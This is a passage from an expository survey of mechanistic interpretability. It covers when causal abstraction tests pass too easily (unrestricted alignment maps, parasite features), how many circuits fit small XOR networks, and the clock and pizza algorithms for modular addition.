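The same could happen with language models of different sizes. If a small model shares an intermediate variable with a medium one, and the medium one shares a variable with a large one, the small and large models may still have no variable in common. To apply an explanation of the small model to the large one, an analyst has to test both against the same H.

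## Proofs and experiments showing that causal tests can be passed too easily

Researchers check whether two networks implement the same high-level model H by testing each network against H, using an alignment map to locate H's variables in the activations. The test is informative only if some networks fail it. But if the map can be any invertible function, almost every network that solves the task passes.

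### The any-network-any-algorithm theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted alignment maps, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for that task. The theorem covers interchange interventions, including several at once, and rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could list them one by one. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
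2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never discards information about its input.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers.

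Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding, because it gives different inputs different activations. This assumption looks the most demanding, since a layer of ReLUs can give different inputs the same activations. Sutter and colleagues also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations.

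Four-bit parity shows how the proof works. Suppose one layer of a network has different activations for each of the sixteen strings. We number the strings by their binary value, so 0001 is 1 and 1011 is 11, and choose a map that turns the activations for string n into the coordinates (n, n). The first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable, and the second is spare. Since the first coordinate identifies the string, we can read any variable's value from it, such as the parity of the first two bits.

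Now we run the network on 1011 and copy in the first coordinate from 0001, which gives (1, 11). No ordinary run produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it stands for. If the algorithm's variable is the parity of the first two bits, its value on 0001 is 0. The last two bits of 1011 also have parity 0, so the algorithm outputs "even". We therefore map (1, 11) to unused activations that make the rest of the network output "even". If the variable is instead the parity of the first three bits, its value on 0001 is still 0, but the fourth bit of 1011 is 1, so the algorithm outputs "odd". We then map (1, 11) to activations that make the rest of the same network output "odd".

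The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer, using the spare coordinates to record the input and earlier interventions. A small enough change to the activations doesn't alter a clear answer, so uncountably many activations lead to each answer. The interventions need only countably many of them, so there are always unused activations left.

In effect, the map contains a table of the algorithm's answers, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a form of extreme overfitting. For pairs of networks, the causal criterion therefore becomes no stricter than requiring them to compute the same function. Networks A and D, which keep running parities in opposite directions, share no intermediate variable under constructive abstraction. But with unrestricted maps, versions of A and D that meet the five assumptions would each implement both algorithms.

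### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A map may exist even if no one can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps. They repeated the earlier DAS experiments on hierarchical equality (deciding whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ) with three kinds of map. One used the neurons as they are, one was linear like the original rotations, and one was a RevNet, an invertible neural network whose size they could vary.

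With linear maps, the scores for the algorithm that compares both pairs fell substantially in the third layer, as if that layer no longer contained the algorithm's variables. With the RevNet, the scores were close to perfect in all three layers. So whether a layer seems to contain a variable depends on the map. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights.

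One rival algorithm, which stores only the identity of the first object, stayed at about 50% with every map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* traces this to the limited size of the RevNet. The RevNet couldn't get above 55% on its own training examples when there were 1,280,000 of them, but it reached over 99% when there were only 1,000. Geiger and colleagues, who don't regard the theorem as fatal, concede that interventions too complex to find or carry out may not make a good explanation.

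The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The answer is B in the first case and A in the second. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task, but with a RevNet as the map, all four reached an IIA of 100% before they were trained. A model with random weights has no method for working out who received the mango, so the trained map must have supplied it.

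The maps also worked on sentences outside their training data, but IIA was low when the test sentences shared no names with the training sentences. A map that had found a real variable for the order of the names should work whatever the names are.

As the model trained, simpler maps became enough to score well. The 410-million-parameter model started to get the task right around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet scored nearly 100% at every stage, even before the model was trained, and a four-layer one did almost as well apart from a dip at step 1,000. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

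This suggests comparing networks by finding the simplest map that makes each of them match the algorithm, but nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Simple maps may miss information that a network stores in a complicated way, while complex maps can make any network match. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read a property from a network's activations, and never settled it.

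The theorem no longer applies when the maps are restricted to linear ones, as they usually are, so two networks that compute the same function can again get different verdicts. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear map, which gives the restriction some support. A "different" verdict would still be unreliable if one network stored the variable non-linearly, as the small recurrent networks that repeat symbols do.

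### Parasite features: how linear maps can fail

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. Their thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". They add a neuron that records whether the subject of the sentence is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. The new model behaves exactly like the old one, and gender has no influence on its verbs. A linear map can still make it look as if feminine subjects cause plural verbs.

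To see how, suppose the activations have two coordinates. The first is the idle gender neuron, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The second controls the verb, with negative values leading to "is" and positive values to "are". Both subjects are singular, so "man" is (−1, −1) and "woman" is (1, −1). An interchange intervention on one coordinate of a linear map changes the base activations h(b) to

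h(b) + [r · (h(s) − h(b))] w,

where h(s) are the source activations, r is the direction the map reads from, and w is the direction it writes to. The map can use any two directions for which r · w = 1. We choose r = (1, 0), which reads only gender, and w = (1, 1), which changes both coordinates. If we copy from "woman" into "man", the difference along r is 2, so the result is (−1, −1) + 2·(1, 1) = (1, 1). The model now continues with "are".

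Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It joins a discriminative direction, which separates two classes of input, to a steering direction, which changes the output, although the model doesn't connect the two. They prove that a linear map can do this under three conditions:

- **Steering.** Moving the activations beyond a threshold t in one direction produces one output, and moving them beyond −t produces the other.
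- **Discrimination.** The two classes of input lie on opposite sides of zero along another direction, each more than a distance d away.
- **Separation.** The two directions aren't parallel, and g/v > (m + t)/(2d). Here g is the smallest distance between any ordinary activation and a steering threshold, v is the largest spread within a class along the discriminative direction, and m is the largest size of any ordinary activation along the steering direction.

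The inequality guarantees that a suitable amplification factor k exists. The map multiplies the difference between source and base by k and adds the result along the steering direction. If the inputs belong to different classes, they differ by more than 2d, and the shift must cross the threshold from any starting point, so k·2d must be at least m + t. If they belong to the same class, the shift must not cross a threshold, so k·v must be less than g. For example, if d = 1, v = 0.1, t = 2 and m = 0.5, then g = 1.5, and any k between 1.25 and 15 works.

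The proof also assumes that the network gives the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes. A related theorem for pure rotations, which can't amplify differences, requires stricter conditions, including that d is greater than m + t. The example above fails this condition because d is 1 and m + t is 2.5.

### Gender, number and the carry digit

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates all the activations and then applies a linear transformation to two of the new coordinates, one of which the intervention replaces. In Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters, they looked for a variable that makes verbs singular after masculine subjects and plural after feminine ones. Neither English nor the model follows such a rule. After training on 400 pairs of sentences, the maps still gave strong control over the verb on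 50 new pairs, and did so more consistently than rotations.

But rotations aren't always safer. In GPT-2 Medium, they shifted the relative probability of singular and plural verbs by a factor of about 12 in the best layer, roughly as much as the more flexible maps did.

Nobody would propose the gender variable, so it is easy to reject. The second case is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed the variable. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, possibly by storing whether the ones digits produce a carry. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If we copy the carry variable from the second sum into the first, the answer should become 81. Rotations can't find this variable, but the more flexible maps can, most successfully in layer 20.

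Three further results suggest that this variable is a parasite:

- The researchers plotted the model's output for every position in the two coordinates. The sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For a real feature, ordinary agreement between subject and verb in Pythia-1B, the inputs lay in the regions that produce their own outputs.
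- The same method could make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. A carry has no reason to add 7.
- Removing both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of coordinates in ten trials left an average of 99.12%.

The second result seems the most convincing because it shows that a high score was possible regardless of the carry's role. The ablation is weaker evidence because the drop was slightly larger than for random coordinates, and later parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing one. None of this rules out that Llama stores the carry elsewhere, perhaps non-linearly.

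The definition also has a gap, because a feature is a parasite only if its two directions are "causally independent" in the model, and Sutter and colleagues leave this term informal. Gender and verb number are unrelated in grammar, but a carry should affect the tens digit, so the case for calling the carry feature a parasite depends entirely on evidence about the model's internals.

High IIA on the same algorithm with linear maps is therefore not enough to show that two networks work alike. One might use a carry variable while the other has only the two unconnected directions. Plotting the outputs and ablating the coordinates in both networks could reveal the difference.

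### Interpretability illusions and the dispute over them

Parasite features extend the idea of interpretability illusions, which Makelov and coauthors warned about in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, an illusion also combines two directions. One separates the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it doesn't vary between ordinary inputs but would change the output if activated. Copying activations along a direction between the two activates the dormant one, so the output changes as if the researcher had found the variable the model uses.

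Makelov and coauthors considered such interventions unfaithful because they exploit directions that later layers ignore. Wu and coauthors replied that genuine features can involve such directions too. Suppose a network stores a feature by changing two neurons by equal amounts, and later layers read only the first. Copying the feature also changes the second neuron, which has no effect. The feature is still genuine, because ordinary inputs also change the first neuron and later layers use that change.

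This reply works against a rule that rejects every intervention involving ignored directions. It is less effective as a defense of parasite features, because their directions may not be ignored. The discriminative direction may carry information that the model uses for something else, and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. The objection to parasite features is that the intervention connects these two directions when the model itself does not. Sutter and colleagues treat the earlier illusions as a special case of this.

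### Wrong accounts that pass without an alignment map

Even when the map is simple and correct, a causal test can also accept a wrong account if the test inputs are too limited. Suppose one network chooses "is" or "are" according to the subject of a sentence, and another according to the noun nearest the verb. We test them only on sentences whose two nouns have the same number, such as "The key next to the counter" and "The keys next to the counters". Copying the first network's stored value from one of these sentences to another always has the effect that the nearest-noun account predicts. Each network therefore passes as an implementation of either account, although the two give different answers when the nouns differ in number. On "The keys next to the counter", the first network answers "are" and the second answers "is".

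The two networks thus count as the same on the limited inputs but different on a wider set. One could add the restriction on inputs to the account, for example "if both nouns have the same number, the network uses the nearest one". The account's predictions would then be correct, but it would still misdescribe the first network's mechanism.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and coauthors proposed in 2022, has a related weakness. The analyst states what information each part of a network carries. The test then replaces each part's activation with its value on another input, chosen at random from the inputs for which that information is the same. If the analyst is right, the network should perform as well as before.

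This procedure can't detect when an account attributes more information to a network than it stores. Network A stores the parity of the first three bits, but suppose an analyst claims that it stores how many of them are ones. The test replaces A's value on 1,0,1 with its value on another string with two ones, such as 1,1,0. Strings with the same number of ones always have the same parity, so nothing changes and the account passes. IIA can't detect the error either, because the counting algorithm and A give the same output after every such swap. Both tests would therefore accept A and C as networks that keep a running count, though only C does.

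A test that measures only average performance can also miss mistakes that cancel out. Suppose a network copies its first input bit, but the correct answers are coin flips, so it is right half the time. To test the false claim that its output doesn't depend on the input, we replace that bit at random. The network is still right half the time, so the claim passes. Comparing the network's outputs on each input before and after the replacement would expose the error.

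### Adding conditions

Another reply is to add axioms that an implementation must satisfy besides giving the right outputs after interventions. An obvious one is that the activations assigned to a variable must determine its value. This rules out the running count for A, because a parity of 0 is compatible with a count of either 0 or 2, so A and C differ again at that level of detail. *Parasite Features* mentions this condition but assumes, without testing, that transformers meet it.

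The any-network-any-algorithm theorem still holds under the condition. In the proof, each coordinate identifies the whole input and so determines the value of every variable. Parasite features can also meet the condition, because their discriminative direction separates the two classes perfectly.

We could also require that the activations represent the right thing, which they do only if the network uses the information they carry. This would exclude parasites, because the model doesn't use gender to choose the number of a verb. But the condition depends on what counts as use. Geiger and colleagues think their circuit meets it even though it never compares the second pair of objects, provided that interventions may replace whole rules. Excluding that circuit would require restricting the interventions, which again means restricting the maps.

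### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

We can also judge an account by how well it predicts behaviour on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues want stricter limits on maps for this purpose. Researchers usually need such predictions because they see only a small sample of what a system does, and most tasks have no complete list of inputs.

Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and coauthors (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and then predicted whether the models would answer correctly on changed versions of a task. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might be changed to give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The variables helped predict the models' behaviour in cases that could mislead other methods. Roughly, a model answered correctly when it had matched the new input to the method it already used.

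For a pair of networks, this criterion requires a shared account to predict both networks' answers on new inputs, including their mistakes. It separates the two networks that choose verbs by different nouns when tested on sentences where those nouns differ in number. It also counts against the RevNet maps that failed on new names. The carry variable in Llama is a harder case, because its map was accurate on 1,000 sums outside the training data. New inputs must differ from the old ones in a way that matters to the account, and choosing them requires some idea of how the account could be wrong.

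Prediction also can't distinguish networks that agree on every input, such as A and B. To tell the running parity from the tree of pairs, we still have to intervene on the networks' internal values, using a restricted set of maps.

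## Exhaustive search: how many algorithms fit one small network

Restricting the maps rules out some false matches, but a network may still pass the test for several algorithms. To see how often this happens, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). They call the explanation of a behaviour "identifiable", a term from statistics, if only one meets the accepted criteria.

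The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It learned to compute XOR, which is whether two bits differ. The network has 18 connections, so there are 2^18, or 262,144, ways to choose which ones to keep. With five units in each hidden layer, it would have 40 connections and over a trillion choices.

### Two ways to search

An explanation has to say what algorithm the network runs and where in the network each step happens. Researchers can start from either end.

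Méloux and colleagues' "where-then-what" strategy begins with a circuit that gives the right answers on its own. The researcher then interprets the circuit by deciding which activations of each unit count as true and which as false, which determines the logic gate the unit computes. The interpretation has to be consistent on every input. In the XOR network, this search found 85 circuits that made no errors, with a total of 45,543 valid interpretations, or about 536 per circuit.

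The "what-then-where" strategy begins with an algorithm and looks for places in the network that could hold its variables. Méloux and colleagues scored each placement by its interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). They tried two algorithms for XOR:

- **OR–NAND:** (x1 OR x2) AND (x1 NAND x2). At least one bit is 1, and the bits are not both 1.
- **Difference:** (NOT x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND NOT x2). Only the second bit is 1, or only the first.

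| x1, x2 | x1 OR x2 | x1 NAND x2 | NOT x1 AND x2 | x1 AND NOT x2 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms share no intermediate value, even if we swap 0 and 1 in some columns. Yet *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports 159 placements of these two algorithms with perfect IIA.

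### What the counts include

These numbers don't mean that the network runs 85 or 159 algorithms. To see what they count, we can combine two small networks from the earlier discussion of input-output functions. One compares the bits and the other counts the ones. The combined network has four hidden units:

p = max(0, x1 − x2),
q = max(0, x2 − x1),
u = max(0, x1 + x2),
v = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1).

It answers "different" if p + q + u − 2v is greater than 0.5.

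There are sixteen ways to keep some of these units and set the rest to zero. Six of them give the right answer on all four inputs, but only two of those contain no smaller working circuit. One consists of p and q, which carry out the difference algorithm. The other consists of u and v, which carry out OR–NAND if we read any positive u as "OR is true" and any positive v as "NAND is false". Each of the other four is one of these pairs plus spare units. So counting working circuits gives six, although there are only two methods.

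Some algorithms on a list may also be the same one in different notation. In an appendix, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR on one network, and four fitted. Two of the four are rewrites of each other by De Morgan's laws, which turn ANDs into ORs by negating their inputs and outputs, and the search placed them on the same neurons. OR–NAND has a similar rewrite, (x1 NOR x2) NOR (x1 AND x2), which negates each intermediate value. Bergstra and Middelburg's relation between programs allows this exchange of 0 and 1. Sun and Toneva would also treat such rewrites as the same, because they call two interpretations equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. That leaves two or three different algorithms for this network.

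XOR is also unusually easy to explain in several ways. It has only four possible inputs, so a unit that we read as true or false can show only 2^4 = 16 patterns, each corresponding to a two-input logic gate. Any such unit in any network therefore computes some gate, regardless of training. This may partly explain why such searches also find many incompatible explanations in networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper from the same group, compares such results to a brain-imaging study in which the standard analysis appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people.

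### Changing the network, the task and the training

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiments as showing that the number of valid explanations grows dramatically with network size. Méloux and colleagues also varied the length of training, added noise and trained networks on several functions at once, but none of these changes made the explanation unique in general.

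*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examines which conditions make a network's mechanism more likely to be unique. It also uses small networks trained on Boolean functions, and it confirms that wider hidden layers lead to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage a network to use fewer connections were only weakly related to uniqueness, and the complexity of the task mattered much more. On simpler tasks, networks tended to settle on one causal pathway but had more redundant circuits around it, so the number of circuits can rise even when the number of mechanisms falls.

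### Three ways to compare sets of algorithms

If each network fits a set of algorithms, the question of whether two networks run the same algorithm becomes a question about two sets. It has at least three readings:

1. The sets overlap, so some algorithm fits both networks.
2. The sets coincide, so every algorithm that fits one network also fits the other.
3. The simplest members agree, so the simplest algorithm for one network is also the simplest for the other.

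We consider only two algorithms, OR–NAND and the difference algorithm, and say that an algorithm fits a network if some circuit in the network carries it out. Both fit the combined network. That network came from the counting network, which only OR–NAND fits, and the comparing network, which only the difference algorithm fits. If we measure simplicity by the number of gates, OR–NAND is simpler, with three gates, while the difference algorithm has five, including two NOTs.

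| Pair | Sets overlap | Sets coincide | Simplest members agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined and counting | yes | no | yes |
| Combined and comparing | yes | no | no |
| Counting and comparing | no | no | no |

Neither the overlap reading nor the earlier relation of sharing some high-level model is transitive. Overlap also becomes easier to satisfy as networks grow, because larger sets of algorithms are more likely to have a member in common. Requiring the sets to be identical becomes harder, because one extra algorithm in either set breaks the match. If the sets grow as fast as the experiments suggest, almost all large networks could count as the same under the overlap reading and almost all as different under the identical-sets reading.

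Comparing only the simplest members avoids both problems but requires a measure of simplicity. If "x1 AND NOT x2" counts as a single gate, the difference algorithm also has three gates, and the combined network no longer has a single simplest algorithm. As in Pylyshyn's problem, the result depends on which operations count as primitive.

Even counting components doesn't always single out one circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four notions of a minimal circuit and separates them with a small Boolean network that outputs the parity of five values. Suppose the second and third values are always equal but not always 0, so they cancel out. A circuit with the first three values then stops working if we remove only the second or only the third, so it is minimal in the sense that we can't remove any single component. But it still works if we remove both, so it isn't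 the smallest circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds an example in which a symmetry of the model exchanges two minimal explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose two virtues besides simplicity for choosing between valid explanations. An explanation should be hard to vary, so that changing its details would spoil it, and it should be fruitful. These are reasonable grounds for preferring one explanation of a single network, but they are harder to use when comparing two networks, because researchers who weigh the virtues differently could pick different algorithms and disagree about whether the networks match.

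### Accepting several explanations or tightening the criteria

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is meant to predict or control a network, but that uniqueness matters more if the goal is to understand the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) goes further and rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. On this pluralist view, we should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in a given research context.

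Pluralism works well for De Morgan rewrites, which make all the same predictions. It works less well for the combined network. On the input 1,0, the difference algorithm predicts that setting p to zero will change the answer to "same". But u is still 1, so the answer stays "different". Anyone trying to control the network would need to know this, so judging explanations by whether they help with control already rules out the claim that p and q alone decide the answer.

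The alternative is to make the criteria stricter. Interchange interventions on the combined network do this, because copying p from the run on 0,0 into the run on 1,0 also sets p to zero. No other assignment of the four units to the difference algorithm's variables passes either. OR–NAND passes if we assign p, q and u together to OR and v to NAND, because p + q + u is 0 when both bits are 0 and 2 otherwise. The combined network now fits only OR–NAND. It matches the counting network on all three readings and the comparing network on none, so the choice of criterion matters more here than the choice of reading.

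*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that adding interventions can shrink the set of possible explanations but never enlarge it. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that remains instead of one arbitrary choice. This seems right for comparing networks too, since reporting only one algorithm for each network could make a matching pair look different. But stricter tests don't guarantee a single answer, as the 159 placements in the XOR network had already passed an interchange test.

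### From XOR to language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Even GPT-2, a small one, has about 32,500 connections between components in the usual computational graph. Researchers have instead searched for a few circuits that differ as much as possible.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for different circuits that work out whether John or Mary received the drink. After finding one, they searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit preferred the correct name in every test sentence. Across twenty such searches, the circuits used 7,382 connections in total, and only 11 appeared in every circuit.

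Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms are active side by side during normal operation. Their own figures give some reason to doubt this. Removing the first circuit leaves about 93% of the second in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly below chance. Perhaps the 96 shared connections are essential, or perhaps the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive. In either case, a circuit that can do a task alone may not be a separate method that the full model uses. Because the two studies define a circuit differently, Chen and colleagues see the XOR experiments as evidence about how networks overlay information, not as direct evidence about circuits in transformers.

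Bayat Makou and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from a similar finding. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after A B C when A B C D had appeared earlier, followed by other words. They drew the words from four frequency bands and added a mixed condition. Circuits from different bands had different connections, and so did repeated extractions from the same band. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and activations from one band could replace those from another. In all but the smallest model, a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

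Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the model used one computation and that the search method picked out different parts of it. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing, depending on a cue. The tests distinguished the two rules. They offer their results as evidence that non-identifiability persists beyond toy models. However, this kind of non-identifiability is less serious for comparing algorithms, because the algorithm may not be ambiguous even though its location in the network is.

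An exhaustive search is still possible within a small part of a large model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected twelve neurons at a time in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The models answered questions with two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying in all twelve neurons' activations from a question about only the first step made the model prefer that step's answer ("France" in this example) to the final answer ("Paris") on 28 of the 32 questions tested across the models. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each had the same effect on their own.

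Separate subsets were more common when the model was unsure. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model slightly preferred the right answer, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it strongly preferred it. If this holds up, explanations may be closer to unique where a model is confident. However, Yavuz chose the dividing line between slight and strong preferences after seeing some of the results. The experiment also counts ways to change an answer, and there may be more of these than ways the model reaches it.

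## Modular addition: one algorithm or several in fully analysed networks

Some networks are too large to search exhaustively but small enough that researchers can explain almost everything they do. The best-studied ones learn modular addition, the task on which researchers used tensor similarity to trace the phases of grokking. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 12, this is clock arithmetic, in which three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In 2023 researchers described two algorithms for this task in trained networks, but others have since argued that they are the same algorithm.

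### Numbers on circles

A network that learns the task usually places the numbers on circles. It stores a vector for each number, called an embedding, and part of the embedding of a has the form

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p.

The frequency k is the whole number of times we go around the circle when counting from 0 to p. With k = 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours. With p = 59 and k = 17, the neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52, because 7 × 17 = 119, which is one more than a multiple of 59. Most networks use several frequencies, each with its own circle.

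Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) explain in *Beyond Neural Collapse* why circles are so common. They calculate that arranging the answers in a circle greatly reduces the penalty that weight decay places on large weights, while spreading them further apart would improve the network's scores only slightly. A circle takes only two dimensions, whereas spreading 97 answers as far apart as possible, as theory predicts a network will do, takes 96.

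### The clock and the pizza

Neel Nanda and coauthors found the first algorithm in a transformer in 2023. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named it the clock. For each frequency, it has three steps:

1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Add their angles, using cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb and sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.
3. Score each possible answer c by how closely its direction matches the result: cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc = cos(w(a+b−c)).

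The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The second step has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which a transformer's attention can do. Zhong and colleagues wondered what would happen without it, so they trained a transformer with constant attention, which can only add the two embeddings. They found a different algorithm, which they named the pizza:

1. Place a and b on the circle, as before.
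2. Take the midpoint of the two points, which is cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
3. Double the midpoint's angle.
4. Score each answer c by comparing directions, as before.

The midpoint lies at half the angle we want, or directly opposite if the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle removes this ambiguity, because a half turn becomes a full turn. The network can do it with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and absolute values are easy to build from ReLUs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. The final score is

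|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. Take p = 12, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 9. The two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, at 90 and 270 degrees, so their midpoint is the centre. The pizza factor is |cos(−90°)| = 0, so the pizza gives every answer a score of 0. The clock still gives the correct answer, 0, a score of 1, and gives 1 a score of 0.87. The pizza fails because the midpoint doesn't determine the sum here. The numbers 4 and 10 have the same midpoint, but their sum is 2 modulo 12.

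When the modulus is a prime such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other on a circle, and pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. If a and b differ by 29, the pizza factor is 0.03 for k = 1 but almost 1 for k = 2. Using several frequencies also helps the clock. With k = 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.994, so a little noise could reverse their order. With k = 17, the next number scores −0.24, so adding the two circles' scores gives 2 for the correct answer and about 0.76 for the next number.

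For p = 12, using more frequencies doesn't help the pizza algorithm compute 3 + 9, because the factor is 0 for every odd k, and every even k puts 0 and 6 at the same point. But Zhong and colleagues found that their network had learned another remedy, which they call accompanying pizzas. For each main circle, it had a second one with twice the frequency. In our example, 3 and 9 both lie at 180 degrees on the second circle, so their midpoint is there too. Reversing this direction gives 0 degrees, the position of the correct answer on the first circle. For 4 and 10, the same procedure gives 60 degrees, the position of 2.

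### Measuring the difference

Zhong and colleagues compared the constant-attention transformer with an ordinary one, both trained with p = 59. One of their two main measures, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The measure is 1 for the pizza algorithm, because it uses only the sum of the embeddings and so responds identically to both changes. The responses generally differ in the clock algorithm, which multiplies the embeddings.

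Distance irrelevance tests whether the score of the correct answer depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of these scores among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. A low value suggests that the network uses the pizza algorithm.

| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
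| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With a single circle, the constant-attention network got only 32.8% of sums right, and it failed completely for certain differences between a and b, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the resulting scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

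The two formulas overlap so much that a good fit to one isn't strong evidence against the other. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock's formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial pizza scores, and the pizza's formula explains the same share in artificial clock scores. For a single frequency, the pizza factor averages 2/π and its square averages 1/2, so the clock's formula should explain (2/π)² ÷ 1/2 = 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance. Distance irrelevance separates the formulas better. It was between 0.976 and 0.990 in the paper's own networks, and Zhong and colleagues count a network as a pizza only if it is below 0.6.

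Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with a mixture of constant and ordinary attention. More ordinary attention made the clock more likely, and wider networks needed more of it before they switched to the clock. Some networks may be hybrids that use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. The others had embeddings on lines or looping curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

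### A pizza that gives clock scores

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, examined how constant-attention networks double the angle. Each unit in the nonlinear layer responds to a wave with some starting angle φ, called its phase, and sends its output to the answers as a wave with a phase of about 2φ. If there were infinitely many units with evenly spread phases, their contributions would add up to an integral:

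∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π.

A real network has a limited number of units, so it approximates the integral the way rectangles approximate the area under a curve. Each unit supplies one rectangle, so two pizza networks with different units can still approximate the same integral. For the four frequencies in the main network, the approximation was off by 3% to 5%.

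Yip and colleagues also used this account to prove limits on the error without trying every input. The limits were loose, at 48% to 70%, but an account that missed the layer's structure would probably give no useful limit. They then trained 150 more networks, for a total of 151. In 100 of these, every unit had the same main frequency in its input and output. Across those 100 networks, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

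More surprisingly, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the main network's scores and the pizza formula only 86%, although these networks were expected to be pizzas. Yip and colleagues traced this to weaker waves at twice each main frequency, which resemble the accompanying pizzas. These waves add an amount proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)), which supports the correct answer most strongly when a and b are opposite and the pizza factor is zero.

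Let d be the angle between a and b. The pizza factor |cos(d/2)| varies between 0 and 1. If we add −0.4 · cos d, the total stays between 0.4 and about 0.71, so the score depends much less on d. Zhong and colleagues probably got a better fit to the pizza algorithm because they isolated one circle at a time, which removed the doubled frequency.

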